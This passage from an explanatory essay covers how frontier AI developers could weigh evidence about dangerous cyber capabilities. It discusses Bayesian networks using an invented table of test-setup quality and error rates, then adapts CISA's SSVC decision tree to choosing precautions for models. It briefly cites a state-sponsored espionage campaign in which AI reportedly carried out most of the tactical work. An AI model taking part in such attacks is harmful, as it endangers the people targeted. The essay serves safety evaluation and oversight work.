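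### Combining the evidence in a network

Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative, and propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which ones influence others and a table of probabilities for each. When evaluators learn one fact, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others. The facts can come from benchmarks, experts' attempts to misuse a model, or real attacks. Jackson and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

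A small invented network shows how this could help with the problem of related errors. Suppose that there is a 75 percent chance that the testers' tools and prompts are good and a 25 percent chance that they are poor. The quality of the set-up affects both tests:

| Set-up | Capable models that build an exploit | Capable models that pass the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 95% |
| Poor | 15% | 55% |
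| Average | 60% | 85% |

The averages and false alarm rates are the same as in the example of 1,000 models. But if a model from that group fails both tests, the chance that it is capable is 15 percent, compared with 9 percent when the errors were unrelated.

The network also shows why checking the set-up is worthwhile. If a model with known abilities succeeds and convinces the testers that their tools are good, the probability that a model has the capability after failing twice falls to 2 percent. If they discover that the tools were poor, it rises to 39 percent. For the invented model with a high score and no exploit, the probability is 38 percent with a good set-up and 54 percent with a poor one. A better set-up would make this model's missing exploit more reassuring, but would not come close to ruling out the capability.

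A real network would need many more probabilities, and evaluators would have to guess a lot of them. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to publish such numbers because they were so subjective. Precise results from guessed inputs could also look more certain than they are. Still, if a developer has to write down its guesses, others can dispute them one by one, which is hard to do with a conclusion reached by considering the evidence "all together". Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations. Their worked example is about phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information), so it doesn't test how well the method would handle working exploits.

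### SSVC and separate inputs

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for using different kinds of evidence without combining them into a single score. CERT/CC developed it as an alternative to prioritising vulnerabilities by CVSS score. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, analysts assess whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to public well-being. Their answers lead to one of four decisions, in increasing order of urgency: Track (repair it on the normal schedule), Track*, Attend, and Act (repair it as soon as possible).

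The question about exploitation has three possible answers: none known, a public proof of concept, or active attacks. Suppose the photo flaw described earlier affects a hospital's essential systems. An attack would be easy to automate and would give complete control, so the decision is Attend even with no known exploit. It becomes Act once attacks begin. On a hobbyist's website, the same flaw starts at Track and rises only to Attend once attacks begin. Its CVSS base score would be 9.8 in all four cases.

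A developer could build a similar decision tree for models, with one question about what the model has demonstrated and another about how much damage the capability could do. The hypothetical model has demonstrated no exploit, but its capability could do severe damage. The developer would give it more scrutiny than a harmless model, for example by monitoring it more closely and testing it again with better tools, but would not automatically apply the strictest restrictions.

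The decision tree for models would need a different question about exploitation, however. CISA reserves its most urgent decision for flaws under active attack, which is reasonable when the same staff must repair thousands of flaws and most will never be exploited. A developer assesses only a few new models each year, and if it waited for real attacks before taking its strongest precautions, attackers would already have the model. A working exploit in the laboratory would therefore have to be enough to trigger those precautions.
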